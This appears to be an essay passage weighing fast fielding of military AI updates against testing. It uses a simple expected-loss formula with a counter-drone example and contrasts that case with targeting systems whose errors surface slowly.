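In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth called approval cycles of months and years unacceptable and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This can be true in a war. If a detector misses a new kind of attack drone, soldiers may die each week that an update spends in testing. Supporters of early fielding add that only real use provides data on the enemy's current equipment, so a model may be out of date by the time testing ends.

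The argument for more testing is that undetected faults also kill people, and that soldiers stop trusting software that fails them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI". He said testing helps operators understand where a system works and where it does not. In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were concerned agencies were putting fast adoption ahead of effective governance.

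How fast anyone would notice a bad update decides much of this dispute. Suppose that a test takes *T* weeks and would reveal any serious fault, and that an update has a chance *q* of containing one. A good update prevents *g* losses a week, while a faulty one causes *h* extra losses a week until someone notices after *D* weeks. Fielding at once is then better if

(1 − *q*) × *g* × *T* > *q* × *h* × *D*

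Suppose a good update would stop 30 more attack drones a week, a faulty one would let 60 more through, one update in five is faulty, and testing takes two weeks. Waiting for the test lets through 48 extra drones on average, while fielding the update immediately lets through an average of 12 extra for each week that a fault goes unnoticed. Testing first is therefore better only if the defenders would take more than four weeks to notice a fault.

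Defenders usually notice quickly when a counter-drone weapon fails, because the drone that gets through explodes. This makes counter-drone weapons the strongest case for Hegseth's approach. An early start is much harder to justify for a system that proposes buildings or people as targets. Its errors may take months to come to light, if they ever do, so *D* is large. The strike on the school in Minab, whatever part software played in it, shows how long the findings of an investigation can stay out of public view.

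The formula counts all losses as equal, so it does not suit faults where one failure is too many, such as one that makes a defensive weapon shoot down an airliner. It also requires the army to know *q*, which it can hardly estimate without testing some updates. Stored regression tests lower *q* and take hours rather than weeks, so even a strong case for speed does not justify skipping them.

The argument that early use produces better data holds only if someone collects the data. After special operators in Somalia disconnected Project Maven's early software, for example, it produced no more data from their missions. If a project's officials don't know whether anyone will monitor the model, the project may get neither better data nor a timely warning that the model has failed.
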